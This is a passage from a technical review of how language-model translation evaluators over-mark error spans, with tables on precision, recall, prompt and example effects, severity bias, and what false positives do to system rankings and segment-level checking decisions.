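Only xCOMET-XXL over-predicts here, by number of spans or by amount of text. LLaMA-4 marks little text, but about three quarters of what it marks is outside the human spans.

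The four language models' spans are 1.9 to 2.3 times as long as the human ones. PaLM-2's were about 2.5 times as long in 2023. One comparison uses median length in characters and the other uses average length in words, but overlong spans have evidently persisted across several generations of models.

### Translations with one known error

All these ratios depend on how many errors the annotators found. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* also includes a test where the number of errors is known. The test uses an older dataset that pairs a good translation with a version containing one deliberate error. A program finds the difference between the two and makes the same change in a human reference translation. It discards items with several differences or no clear place for the change. Each remaining item contains exactly one error, apart from any flaws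 in the human translation.

The published scores show roughly how many spans a model marks in these texts. If it finds the error and marks n spans in total, its recall for that item is 1 and its F-score is 2 / (1 + n). It follows that

n = 2 × recall / F-score − 1

For the 1,155 accuracy errors, in 20 languages, this gives 1.3 spans per item for GPT-4o-mini and LLaMA-4 and 1.4 for Mistral-Large. With an older prompt, the figures were 2.5, 1.5 and 2.0 respectively. The counts cover only items in which the model found the error, allowing up to three extra tokens on either side. Each item had only one planted error, so most of the spans beyond the first must be false positives.

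Yet these three models marked less than half as many spans as the professionals in the ordinary translations. GPT-4o-mini and LLaMA-4 marked about 1.3 spans where there was one error and about the same number where the professionals marked six. The texts differ in length and content, so this isn't a controlled comparison. But a model that reports one or two errors regardless of translation quality will over-predict on good translations and under-predict on bad ones, and the two can offset each other in an average over a mixed test set.

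Allowing extra tokens in a predicted span raises Mistral-Large's F-score from 0.34 to 0.60 and GPT-4o-mini's from 0.21 to 0.48. The allowance only helps predictions that contain the whole error plus some correct text, so the models had marked many of the errors counted as missed under exact matching, but with spans that were too long.

### Languages with less training data

The precision figures in *SiniticMTError* suggest that models produce fewer false positives in languages they have seen less of, although one might expect more. Five models marked errors in translations from English into Mandarin and into Cantonese, which has far less written text to train on. Precision is the share of marked positions that fall inside gold spans.

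| Model | Mandarin, all errors | Cantonese, all errors | Mandarin, major errors | Cantonese, major errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 40.5 | 51.7 | 26.8 | 14.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40.9 | 59.7 | 25.9 | 19.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 28.1 | 41.4 | 25.7 | 18.9 |
| Phi-4 | 29.3 | 48.2 | 22.8 | 12.2 |
| Qwen3 14B | 44.3 | 57.8 | 29.7 | 14.0 |

All five models are more precise in Cantonese than in Mandarin, by 11 to 19 points, probably because the Cantonese translations contain more errors. They have 6.38 gold spans per sentence, compared with 1.93 in Mandarin, so even random marks would match more often. The Cantonese translations came from a small model chosen partly because it makes mistakes.

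For major errors, precision is instead lower in Cantonese than in Mandarin. Annotators rated only 17% of the Cantonese errors as major, compared with 44% of the Mandarin ones, so a model that calls a Cantonese error major is more likely to be wrong. The models' overall scores also agree less with human scores in Cantonese. GPT-4o's correlation falls from 0.43 in Mandarin to 0.19 in Cantonese, and Phi-4's falls from 0.29 to zero. The models are probably worse at judging Cantonese, but their precision over all errors doesn't show this, and precision alone can't show whether they over-predicted.

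An evaluator can also mark almost no errors in a language it handles poorly. In *Automatic Labelling of Speech Translation Errors*, Macháček, Züfle and Klejch (2026) tested xCOMET-XL on machine translations of one talk and one debate, with an automatic transcript of the speech as the source. In English–Hebrew, it marked almost nothing and had a character F-score of 1.8%, which rose to 14.3% with a correct transcript. Qwen2.5-Omni, a general model that can also take the audio as input, reached 17.5% with the automatic transcript. By contrast, Kanojia and colleagues had found about 40 xCOMET spans for every human one in translations into Chinese and Japanese.

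xCOMET-XL did better in English–Czech, with an F-score of 38.7%. The human benchmark there was 71.9%, but it came from the same annotator repeating the task a month later, and people probably agree with themselves more than with others. Macháček and colleagues describe the systems as reaching about half the precision of humans. Their figures are F-scores, however, which don't separate extra marks from missed errors.

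### Marking other kinds of spans

The same models can mark spans accurately when people agree on what to look for. In *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling*, Štulc and Drchal (2026) had open models copy a text and insert tags around the relevant spans. The table gives the character F-scores of Gemma 4 31B, calculated without checking whether it chose the right label.

| Task | Texts with no gold span | F-score |
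| --- | --- | --- |
| Names in English news | 20% | 94.6 |
| Names in 12 languages | 0% | 92.2 |
| Answers to legal questions | 50% | 55.5 |
| Errors in learners' essays | 0% | 54.0 |
| Translation errors (WMT 2024, ESA) | 0% | 34.0 |
| Toxic passages in online comments | 49% | 25.3 |

Gemma scores lowest on translation errors and toxicity, which both call for judgement. Its difficulty with translation errors is therefore not mainly in locating text. In the toxicity task, the gold annotation can itself create false positives. Every comment is toxic as a whole, but in almost half, no passage got a majority of the annotators' votes, so anything a model marks there counts as a false positive. The translation data has the opposite bias. Štulc and Drchal used only translations with at least one gold error, so a model couldn't lose precision by marking error-free ones.

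Gemma's score for translation errors falls from 34.0 to 14.0 when the label must also be right. Štulc and Drchal report that their method labels 71.8% of minor translation errors as major. The excess of major errors that DeepSeek-V3.2 reported in the ORBIT study may therefore be an extreme case of a wider tendency to overrate severity.

Span counts vary as much in other tasks as in translation. Kasner and colleagues had two models mark factual errors in 84 short texts generated from data. With the same prompt, Llama 3.3 marked 2.4 spans per text and DeepSeek-R1 marked 1.0. Without the prompt's detailed guidelines, Llama's count rose to 3.4 and its F-score fell from 0.20 to 0.11. When prompted to reason first, Llama marked only 0.8 spans per text, because it dropped an error whenever its reasoning produced an argument against it, and its F-score fell to 0.09.

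Models also mark overlong spans in other tasks. In the legal questions, the tagged answers averaged 138 characters, compared with 63 for the gold answers, although tagging tends to produce longer spans than asking the model for a list does.

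## What models flag wrongly and why

Many of the extra errors that models mark concern style. Lu and colleagues ran eight open models released in 2024 or earlier with the GEMBA-MQM prompt on WMT's 2022 data. The models labeled 27% of the errors they reported "style/awkward". Professional annotators gave that label to only 12% of the errors they marked and labeled 39% as mistranslations.

These shares include correct marks as well as false ones. Multiplying each share by the number of errors per segment gives the number of marks per segment in that category, and any excess over the annotators' number can't have a human counterpart. Mixtral-8x22b, for example, reported 0.64 awkward phrases per segment and the annotators marked 0.08, so at least 0.56 per segment had no human style mark.

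| Model | Errors per segment | Most inflated category | Model's errors in that category | Annotators' errors in that category |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tower-13b | 1.75 | awkward style | 0.91 | 0.08 |
| Mixtral-8x22b | 2.20 | awkward style | 0.64 | 0.08 |
| Llama3-8b | 1.49 | grammar | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| Qwen1.5-72b | 1.30 | awkward style | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| Llama3-70b | 1.02 | mistranslation | 0.47 | 0.26 |

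The two Llama models seldom flagged style, so not all language models flag it often. A stylistic flag counts as a false positive only if the annotators ignore style. The linguists in the ORBIT study marked mostly fluency errors, and they might have marked many of the same problems.

For newer models, Almaghout and colleagues give F-scores by category on WMT's 2023 MQM data. A match requires overlapping spans and the same category.

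| Category | Two annotators | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistranslation | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Omission | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Punctuation | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Awkward style | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Grammar | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.16 |

The models' error annotations match a person's almost as well as a second person's do for mistranslations, but hardly at all for punctuation. These figures are F-scores, which combine precision and recall, so DeepSeek-V3.1's 0.01 for awkward style could mean either that it flags many phrases nobody else does or that it hardly uses the category.

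The same study has clearer evidence about error-free segments. On WMT's 2025 ESA data, the F-score for recognising them was 0.47 between two annotators, 0.25 to 0.37 for three of the models, and 0.05 for DeepSeek-V3.1. A score that low almost certainly means DeepSeek marked an error in nearly every segment the annotators had left clean.

Kasner and colleagues examined individual false marks in texts generated from data and in news articles, but not in translations. Some models were too sensitive, flagging rounded numbers as misleading, leftover markup as an error, and a subjective phrase like "long-lasting usage" as a factual mistake. Others misread the data, for instance by reporting that wind speeds were missing when they were present. Occasionally a model marked a span and then explained that the text was correct. Kasner and colleagues expect better guidelines or more examples to fix the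 oversensitivity, but think the misreadings may be a more fundamental problem.

### Instructions

The GEMBA-MQM prompt tells the model to "identify error types in the translation and classify them", which presupposes that there are some. The prompt in *Large Language Models as Annotators for Machine Translation Quality Estimation* (2026) asks for "up to 5 errors", and a model might treat five as a target. Either wording could plausibly cause false positives, but this is conjecture because none of the comparisons described here changes only that wording. Allowing a model to report no errors isn't enough to prevent false positives. Almaghout and colleagues told their models to return an empty list if there were no errors, but DeepSeek-V3.1 still almost never did.

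Whole sets of instructions are easier to compare. Popov and colleagues tried several with GPT-5.2 on their English–Russian data, including some adapted from the guidelines for human annotators. The last column shows the number of false positives per 100 gold spans, calculated as recall divided by precision, minus recall.

| Instructions | Precision | Recall | False positives per 100 gold spans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
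| GEMBA-MQM, with its own three examples | 42.1 | 19.9 | 27 |
| Adapted MQM guidelines | 53.8 | 22.2 | 19 |
| Adapted ESA guidelines | 54.5 | 26.3 | 22 |
| RATE, brief | 48.3 | 26.5 | 28 |
| RATE, with full definitions | 44.7 | 23.9 | 30 |
| RATE, with full definitions and short illustrations | 53.8 | 30.9 | 27 |

GPT-5.2 did not over-predict with any of these prompts, marking about half as many spans as the linguists each time. It still produced about 30% fewer false positives with the adapted MQM guidelines than with GEMBA-MQM, and it found slightly more of the gold errors. Precision also rose by 4 to 11 points for GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, although Gemini's recall fell from 20.3 to 15.3.

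GEMBA-MQM comes with its own examples, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the instructions. Popov and colleagues also ran GEMBA-MQM with the same two examples as the most detailed RATE prompt. GPT-5.2 marked almost the same number of spans with each prompt, about 0.78 per gold span, but precision was 39.4 with GEMBA-MQM and 51.1 with RATE. So the GEMBA-MQM instructions led the model to mark the wrong places more often, even though it marked about as many spans. Nobody knows which part of the instructions causes this.

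In the RATE rows, adding full definitions to the brief prompt lowered precision, and only the short illustrations of what belongs in each category raised it. These results don't support the simple explanation that loose definitions cause false positives. Guidelines mattered more outside translation. When Kasner and colleagues removed the detailed guidelines, DeepSeek-R1 went from 1.0 to 1.6 marks per text and its F-score fell from 0.25 to 0.20. Llama 3.3 changed in the same way, but by more.

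### Worked examples

Worked examples affect how much a model marks more than instructions do. For the ORBIT prompt, linguists jointly annotated translations of eight source segments and settled their disagreements. Popov and colleagues then picked two examples that together covered about 85% of the error categories and severities. When these were added to the most detailed RATE prompt, GPT-5.2 marked about a third more spans. Its recall rose from 30.9 to 39.8 and its precision fell from 53.8 to 51.1.

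That is a good trade when the gold annotation is dense. The next table shows how the same two examples, used with the brief instructions, affected results on WMT's data. "Amount marked" again means predicted spans per gold span.

| Data | Protocol | Amount marked, no examples | Amount marked, two examples | Precision, no examples | Precision, two examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English–German | MQM | 0.8 | 1.1 | 43.2 | 37.1 |
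| Chinese–English | MQM | 0.8 | 1.0 | 55.7 | 49.5 |
| Czech–German | ESA | 1.2 | 1.8 | 27.6 | 22.1 |
| English–Italian | ESA | 3.6 | 5.2 | 14.2 | 11.6 |
| English–Chinese | ESA | 3.9 | 5.7 | 12.9 | 10.7 |

In every language pair, the examples increased the number of spans by 36% to 54% and precision fell. The examples explain part of the evaluator's heavy marking on the ESA data but not most of it, because even without them the evaluator marked almost four spans per gold span in two of the pairs.

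Models may copy the density of errors in their examples, but this is still a conjecture. Testing it would require varying the number of marked errors in the examples and keeping everything else the same.

Poorly annotated examples can make an evaluator less accurate than it is with no examples. GPT-5.2's F-score fell from 39.3 without examples to 37.0 with examples from WMT's 2025 ESA annotations, even though experts had converted these to the RATE categories and severities. Examples annotated by a single RATE expert gave 38.8, and only the jointly corrected examples improved on the prompt without examples. Popov and colleagues don't report precision for this comparison, so the loss could come from extra false positives or from more misses. If models do copy the density of errors marked in their examples, misses are more likely, since ESA annotations are sparse. The number of examples mattered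 less. Results varied more between selections with a single example than with two or more, but the average changed only modestly.

Other studies found less benefit. Almaghout and colleagues found that adding examples did not improve agreement with humans, and left them out. In Kasner and colleagues' test, five examples raised Llama 3.3's F-score from 0.20 to 0.25 and barely changed the number of spans it marked. With five examples, DeepSeek-R1 marked 1.4 spans per text instead of 1.0, and its F-score fell from 0.25 to 0.21.

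### The amount of text judged at once

A model reports far fewer errors when it judges a document all at once than when it judges it piece by piece. Tobias Domhan and Dawei Zhu measured this in *Same evaluation, more tokens*, using WMT's 2024 MQM data. They submitted the text as single segments (103 tokens on average), as whole documents (507) and in groups of five documents (2,713). The text and the human annotations were the same each time, so an ideal evaluator would have found the same errors.

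They also tried what they call focus sentence prompting, in which the model sees the full source and translation but judges only one sentence per call. They report running time and spans per second for two models, and multiplying the two gives the approximate number of spans.

| Model | Prompt | Spans, one document at a time | Spans, five documents at a time | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
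| Qwen2.5-32B | GEMBA-MQM | 64,000 | 23,000 | −64% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | focus sentence | 120,000 | 116,000 | −3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | GEMBA-MQM | 73,000 | 37,000 | −50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | focus sentence | 148,000 | 142,000 | −4% |

The effect of input length is well tested, at least for models of 2024 and early 2025, but its cause is less certain. Domhan and Zhu suggest that models have learned to give short answers. In a large collection of chats, 99% of responses were shorter than 516 tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's error lists for single segments added up to about 1,000 tokens per document, but it wrote only about 300 when it judged the whole document together. Focus sentence prompting supports this explanation, since the model reads just as much text but each answer can be short. However, it also tells the model where to look, and that alone may help. Giving the model five examples of roughly the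 right length hardly increased the number of errors it listed.

Domhan and Zhu attribute the drop in reported errors on long texts to missed errors, but some of it may come from fewer false positives. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on human annotations, and it marked fewer errors on single segments than the prompted models did while still ranking translation systems accurately. At least some of the prompted models' extra marks on short texts therefore seem to add little. One possible reason for the extra marks is that models tend to report an error or two per answer, whatever the translation's quality. Such a model has five chances to report a false error when five clean segments are submitted separately, but only one when they are submitted together.

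Showing a model two translations of the same source in one call also makes it flag fewer errors. When Popov and colleagues did this with Gemini 3 Flash, precision rose from 49.1 to 53.7 and recall fell from 38.9 to 32.5. The longer input or the chance to compare translations could explain the change.

### Preferred labels

A model may also favor certain labels regardless of what the span contains. This is hard to detect in ordinary evaluation, where wrong labels are hard to tell apart from misplaced spans. Kim (2025), in *RUBRIC-MQM*, separated the two with a test called PromptCue, in which the span is already tagged in the translation and the model only has to name the category and severity.

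Kim evaluated Chinese–English translations using GPT-4o with the GEMBA-MQM prompt. In a set of 1,000 segments with equal numbers of major and minor errors, GPT-4o called 64% major and 19% minor. In most of the remaining cases it gave no answer. The errors were also split evenly across ten categories, but GPT-4o chose mistranslation 43% of the time.

The second result is weaker evidence of bias than it looks. In the ordinary WMT data that Lu and colleagues used, 39% of human marks are mistranslations, so GPT-4o may just have been guessing the label that is most often right. That explanation doesn't work for severity, because annotators rated about 39% of the errors in that data as major, while GPT-4o chose major for 77% of the errors it rated either major or minor.

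Another set mixed flawed translations with perfect ones, and GPT-4o recognised none of the perfect ones. The test probably exaggerates this failing, because tags around a phrase suggest that something is wrong with it, and an evaluator in normal use gets no such hint.

Kim suspected that the prompt was partly at fault, since it offers "no-error" as a category but not as a severity, and tried nine variants. Defining or illustrating the categories made almost no difference; GPT-4o recognised at most 0.5% of the perfect translations. When Kim replaced "major" and "minor" with a numerical scale, it recognised 10% to 16%. The way a prompt asks about severity therefore causes some false errors, though clearly not all of them. Some versions made GPT-4o call too many translations error-free. With a 100-point scale and no description of the points, it called 62% of the cases in the balanced set error-free.

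Describing each level of the scale raised the precision of "major" labels from 0.62 to about 0.76. None of the variants did much to reduce the preference for the mistranslation label. Kim attributes these patterns to uneven training data, a reasonable guess that the experiment doesn't test.

Newer models can understate severity as well as exaggerate it. GPT-5.4 found 74.7% of the errors that the linguists considered major, but the figure drops to 61.3% if we count only the spans it placed at level 3 or higher on RATE's five-level scale. It therefore rated many serious errors as slight. The third linguist's figure fell similarly, from 65.3% to 54.0%. DeepSeek-V3.2 exaggerated severity, giving a major rating to half of the errors it flagged.

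### The right error in the wrong place

Some false positives have nothing to do with the model's judgement. They arise when the program that looks up the model's quoted words finds them in the wrong place. Suppose the translation is:

> The old dog is sleeping in the kitchen in today.

The model correctly flags the second "in" as an extra word and quotes "in". A simple search for that quote stops at the first match, inside "sleeping", so the model is scored as having one false positive and one missed error even though its diagnosis is correct.

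When an evaluator quotes a short word or punctuation mark as an error, the quotation is often ambiguous because the same string appears elsewhere in the text. According to *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, 21% of the error spans in WMT's 2024 English–German MQM data occur more than once in their text. Google's team trained its evaluator to extend each ambiguous quotation with neighbouring words until it was unique, but this raised the character F-score by only 0.08 points on a scale of 100. Ambiguous spans made up 22% of the spans in the team's contest entry but only 5% of the marked characters, so they have little effect on a score that counts characters.

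A score that counts spans would drop more. If the first match is correct half of the time, about a tenth of otherwise correct spans would be misplaced. By this rough guess, the misplaced spans would lower precision by several points for an evaluator that is right about half of the time.

Asking for character positions instead of quotations doesn't solve the problem. Almaghout and colleagues asked four models for both, and at least 80% of each model's positions didn't match the words it quoted. They instead searched for the quotation and took the first match, so their F-scores for punctuation and other short errors may be somewhat too low.

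## What false positives do to scores, rankings and decisions

An evaluator can still rank translation systems roughly correctly when most of the error spans it marks are wrong, as AutoMQM did in 2023. False positives that lower every system's score by the same amount don't change the ranking. They matter much more when someone has to decide whether to publish, check or correct a particular translation.

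### False positives that cancel out

Suppose an evaluator finds every real error and also marks some correct text. Averaged over a test set, each system's penalty then has two parts:

average penalty = penalty for real errors + penalty for false positives

The gap between two systems splits in the same way:

gap in penalty = gap in real errors + gap in false positives

If the evaluator marks as much correct text in one system's output as in the other's, the last term is zero.

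Suppose system A averages one minor error and 0.4 major errors per segment, a penalty of 3 points with the usual weights of 1 and 5. System B averages one minor error and 0.6 major errors, a penalty of 4 points. If the evaluator also marks three false minor errors in every segment from both systems, the penalties rise to 6 and 7. The gap is still one point, although only about a third of the evaluator's spans are real errors.

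The number of false positives varies from segment to segment, so they cancel only on average. If they follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent random events, with a mean of 3 per segment for both systems, their contribution to the average gap over n segments has a standard deviation of √(6/n) points. That is 2.4 points for one pair of translations, more than twice the true difference, and 0.1 points for 600 pairs.

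The results of WMT's 2025 contest fit this pattern. Lavie and colleagues report that large language models ranked whole systems well, but that baseline metrics with access to a reference translation beat them on single segments. False positives are only one possible reason, since missed errors add the same kind of noise.

Some false positives cancel out when systems are compared, because they come from the source text, which all systems share. In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, 14% of Mistral-Large's spans fell on text where the English original was already odd, compared with 6% of GPT-5.2's and 8% of the professional translators'. One test question has "terrestrial plants" where it should have "planets", and the German translation repeats the mistake. An evaluator that flags it will flag every system that translated the phrase faithfully. But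 a system that corrects the source avoids the penalty, as the Danish translation did with the clumsy phrase "rate of speed".

Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, show that extra error marks can have little effect on a ranking. Their evaluator prompts GPT-4.1-mini three times, to check accuracy, fluency, and the consistency of names and terms across a document. The consistency check changed the scores of 2,726 of 26,885 items (10.1%), but no two translation systems swapped places. Kim and colleagues had no human annotations at the time, so they couldn't tell how many of the extra marks were false. Some probably were, because the check tended to flag ordinary case and gender endings as inconsistencies, so they discarded its mildest marks.

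### False positives that favour one system

False positives don't cancel out if one system gets more of them than the other. In the example above, A is better than B by one point. If A gets 4.5 false minor errors per segment and B gets 3, their penalties are 7.5 and 7, and B ranks higher.

Longer translations can lose more points to false positives just because they have more words. An evaluator that falsely marks one minor error for every ten words deducts 0.6 points more from a 36-word translation than from a 30-word one. If A produced the longer translation, its lead would shrink from 1 point to 0.4.

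Style can do the same. The evaluation prompt in *North Small Translate* (2026), a paper on Cohere's translation model, has the evaluator mark awkward phrasing as a minor error, so a system with an unusual style may receive more error marks than a bland one. FACET's rankings may show this effect. The WMT test set contains some human translations written from scratch and others made by correcting machine output. In the two language pairs that have both, FACET ranked the corrected machine output first and the translation from scratch fifteenth. Kim and colleagues suggest that the corrected translations may be more polished, or that the evaluator may be lenient toward text that stays close to the source and penalize the freer choices of someone translating from scratch. They leave the question open until human scores are available.

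Much of the test set comes from speech, and Kim and colleagues also found that the evaluator flagged "um" and "uh" as errors in pilot runs. A system that kept these hesitations would have lost points relative to one that dropped them, so they added an instruction to ignore them.

The most damaging pattern is an evaluator that makes more false marks on better translations. For example, an evaluator might always report two major errors per segment, inventing them where necessary. Suppose each major error adds 5 points. System A translates 80% of segments perfectly and makes one major error in each of the rest, so its true average penalty is 1 point per segment. System B translates 60% perfectly and also makes one major error in each of the rest, so its true penalty is 2. The evaluator invents two errors in each perfect segment and one in each faulty segment, which adds 9 points to A's average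 penalty and 8 to B's, giving both systems a penalty of 10. In the reverse pattern, a real error leads the evaluator to also mark other words around it, which exaggerates the gap between the systems but doesn't change their order.

Missed errors make this worse. If the evaluator finds only half of the real penalty in each system's output, it finds only half of the real gap between systems, but the gap in false positives stays the same.

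### The floor at −25

Many evaluators use a floor of −25, which stops a single segment with twenty invented major errors from scoring −100 and distorting a system's average. However, the floor also removes real differences between translations. Suppose two translations of a long paragraph deserve penalties of 14 and 22 points. Two false major errors in each would raise the penalties to 24 and 32, and the floor would limit the second to 25, so the gap shrinks from 8 points to 1. With three false major errors in each, both translations score −25.

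The human scores may not have a floor. In the MQM scores of the 2025 contest, WMT (2025) gave −30 to a segment with six major errors and reserved a fixed score of −25 for untranslated segments. An evaluator whose scores have a floor cannot reproduce the differences between the worst translations there, even if it marks every error correctly.

### Precision and ranking in the ORBIT study

Popov and colleagues measured both ranking and spans, so their data shows how closely the two are related. For each of 300 English–Russian source segments, they checked whether an evaluator's marks and the linguists' marks favoured the same translation. This is a harder test than ranking whole systems, because scores are not averaged over segments.

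Precision made little difference to ranking when the model stayed the same and only the instructions changed. GPT-5.2 was tested with five sets of instructions and the same two examples. Its precision ranged from 37.0% to 52.2%, but the share of translation pairs it ranked correctly stayed between 63.3% and 65.3%, a difference of six pairs. The GEMBA-MQM instructions gave the second-lowest precision but the most correctly ranked pairs. Presumably, one model with one prompt makes much the same false marks on both translations of a sentence, so those marks have little effect on which translation ranks higher.

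Comparing models gives a different result. The table covers eight of the models run with the ORBIT prompt. The average penalty is calculated from the published span counts, with weights of 1 and 5 and no floor.

| Evaluator | Average penalty per segment | Precision | Pairs ranked correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Third linguist | 9.3 | 44.3% | 75.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.8 | 51.2% | 74.7% |
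| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.6 | 49.1% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.8 | 46.2% | 67.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.2 | 46.9% | 65.7% |
| Grok-4 | 12.5 | 35.8% | 56.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12.4 | 35.0% | 53.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 36.4 | 17.4% | 53.0% |
| Qwen-235B | 11.6 | 39.4% | 52.7% |

The more precise models mostly rank translations better, and the last three in the table do little better than chance. This doesn't show that false positives cause the worse rankings, because a weaker model may also misjudge severity and miss more of the errors that separate two translations. Qwen-235B is more than twice as precise as DeepSeek-V3.2 but ranks translations no better. The linguist ranks them best of all, despite being less precise than four of the models in the table.

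DeepSeek-V3.2 heavily over-predicts errors, and its average penalty is 36 points. A floor of −25 would make many of its scores identical.

### The right score for the wrong errors

Gemini 3.1 Pro's average penalty is within a point of the linguist's, although about half of its spans match no gold error. The false positives roughly make up for the errors it missed. The same thing can happen within one sentence:

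> The old dog is sleeping in the kitchen today.

The annotator marks "kitchen" as a major error because the source says the dog is in the garden. The evaluator misses this error and wrongly marks "sleeping" as a major error instead. Both give the translation a score of −5, so the evaluator's score matches the annotator's exactly even though its precision and recall are zero.

Perrella and colleagues suggest that such cases help explain why studies of scores and studies of spans reach different conclusions about whether evaluators now perform as well as people. The main study of scores, *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?* (Proietti, Perrella and Navigli, 2025), took one set of human MQM annotations as gold and ranked the other human annotations alongside automatic evaluators. It measured how well each evaluator reproduced the gold ranking of whole systems and, for segments,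 the share of translation pairs that the evaluator ordered, or tied, as the gold did. The table shows some of the results for WMT's 2023 data.

| Evaluator | En–De systems | En–De segments | Zh–En systems | Zh–En segments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human annotation 2 | 93.2 | 57.7 | 95.2 | 52.9 |
| Human annotation 3 | 93.5 | 58.4 | 95.5 | 51.7 |
| GEMBA-MQM | 94.5 | 58.5 | 93.2 | 52.8 |
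| xCOMET (ensemble) | 92.2 | 61.0 | 91.2 | 54.6 |
| MetricX-23 (no reference) | 92.1 | 62.5 | 88.3 | 53.3 |

GEMBA-MQM matches the human annotations in almost all cases, and the two trained metrics outperform those annotations at the segment level. In the 2024 English–Spanish data, two automatic evaluators ranked systems better than a human ESA annotation did, scoring 86.1 and 85.7 against 80.1.

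In Perrella and colleagues' comparison of error spans, the same two human annotations for English–German scored higher than the best model, with F-scores of 36.7 and 38.2 against 32.4. For Chinese–English, the best model scored between the two human annotations.

Perrella and colleagues offer compensating errors as a hypothesis, and the two studies also mostly tested different evaluators. MetricX predicts a score without marking any errors, so its results can't show whether an evaluator can do well while marking the wrong spans. GEMBA-MQM is better evidence because its score comes entirely from the errors it marks, but Perrella and colleagues didn't include it in their span comparison.

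Proietti and colleagues warn against concluding that evaluators have reached human level. Only 145 source segments in the 2023 English–German data had all the required annotations. On that set, BLEU, which only counts shared word sequences, fell into the same statistical group as most of the human annotations when ranking systems. Their segment measure also favours evaluators that give continuous scores over people, who give discrete ones. In one comparison, a metric that measures only fluency, not meaning, ranked systems as well as a human ESA annotator, which suggests that ranking systems is a weak test of whether an evaluator finds real errors.

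### One segment at a time

A company that uses an evaluator to decide which translations a person must check gets no benefit from averaging. Take the simplest rule, which sends a segment for checking if the evaluator marks anything in it. If false positives follow a Poisson distribution with mean λ per segment, then

share of perfect segments flagged = 1 − e^(−λ)

If false positives fall independently, an evaluator that averages half a false positive per segment flags 39% of perfect segments. At an average of one it flags 63%, and at three it flags 95%. The share rises with segment length, because an evaluator that averages 0.5 false positives per sentence averages 2.5 per five-sentence paragraph, and would flag 92% of perfect paragraphs. If false positives cluster in a few difficult segments, the evaluator flags fewer perfect segments for the same average.

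A rate of 0.5 is not pessimistic. In the ORBIT study, GPT-5.4 marked 1.55 major errors per segment, and 36.5% of those marks did not match a major gold error. That is about 0.57 false major errors per segment, before counting minor ones. The third linguist's rate, calculated the same way, was 0.35. These were hard segments of about 60 words with few perfect translations, so the rate on perfect text could differ.

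How far a flag can be trusted depends on the proportion of segments that are perfect. Suppose an evaluator flags 40% of perfect segments and 90% of faulty ones. The table applies these rates to 1,000 segments, using the lowest and highest proportions of perfect segments that Perrella and colleagues found in WMT's MQM data.

| | English–Spanish, 2024 | Chinese–English, 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect segments | 77.4% | 18.9% |
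| Segments flagged | 513 | 806 |
| Flagged segments with an error | 203 | 730 |
| Chance that a flag is right | 40% | 91% |
| Segments not flagged | 487 | 194 |
| Unflagged segments that are perfect | 464 | 113 |
| Chance that an unflagged segment is perfect | 95% | 58% |

The evaluator is equally good in both columns. In English–Spanish, three out of five checks are needless, but the company can publish the unflagged half with little risk. In Chinese–English, checkers find an error in nearly every flagged segment, but two in five unflagged segments also contain one. As translation systems improve, more text will look like the first column, and a given rate of false positives will waste a larger share of the checkers' time.

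An evaluator that flags every segment, as DeepSeek-V3.1 nearly did on WMT's 2025 data, would be right 23% of the time in English–Spanish, the same as picking segments at random.

The shares of perfect segments come from human annotators, who leave some real errors unmarked, so a few of the 310 checks counted as needless in the first column would reveal an error.

### WMT's contest for error-free segments

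WMT's new contest for 2026 tests this decision, and entries are not allowed to use a reference translation. WMT (2026) counts a segment as error-free if the human annotator scored it at 85 or more out of 100 and marked no error span. A translation with no marked errors and a score of 80 therefore counts as faulty, as does one that ignores the extra instructions supplied with some texts.

"Positive" has the opposite meaning in this contest, because the label to find is "error-free". A false error span in a perfect segment produces a false negative. The main measure is the Matthews correlation coefficient, computed from the numbers of true and false positives (TP, FP) and negatives (TN, FN):

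MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

For the evaluator in the table, MCC is 0.42 on the English–Spanish segments and 0.49 on the Chinese–English ones. MCC varies much less between the two than the reliability of a flag does, so it is suitable for comparing evaluators across languages. A company would still need the reliability figures for its own texts. WMT planned to report precision and recall as secondary measures. One of its baselines labels every segment as faulty, as an extreme over-predictor would.

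FACET labels a segment error-free only if none of its three checks marks an error, so a single false span is enough to deny a perfect translation that label. Adding the consistency check changed 10.1% of the scores but only 0.7% of these labels, because an extra mark changes a label only if the segment had no marks before.

Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, ask GPT-5.4 for a quality score without having it list errors or their spans, and call a segment error-free if the score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold flags more good segments needlessly but misses fewer errors. Two of their test systems separated good translations from bad ones about equally well at the best threshold for each, but one lost accuracy quickly when the threshold moved and the other didn't. They preferred the less sensitive kind, even if its best accuracy was slightly lower, because WMT was using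 a new annotation protocol and they could not know how strict its annotators would be.

That caution looks justified. Kanojia and colleagues counted 561,481 error spans in the 102,060 annotation items of WMT's 2026 human evaluation, or 5.5 per item, compared with about 1.3 per translation in the 2025 ESA data that Perrella and colleagues describe. Longer segments may explain part of the increase. If the 2026 annotators also marked errors in a larger share of segments, a threshold chosen on the 2025 data will classify too many translations as error-free.

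Neither team had official results when it described its entry, so how well evaluators do at this task remains unclear from their papers.

### What highlighted errors do to editors

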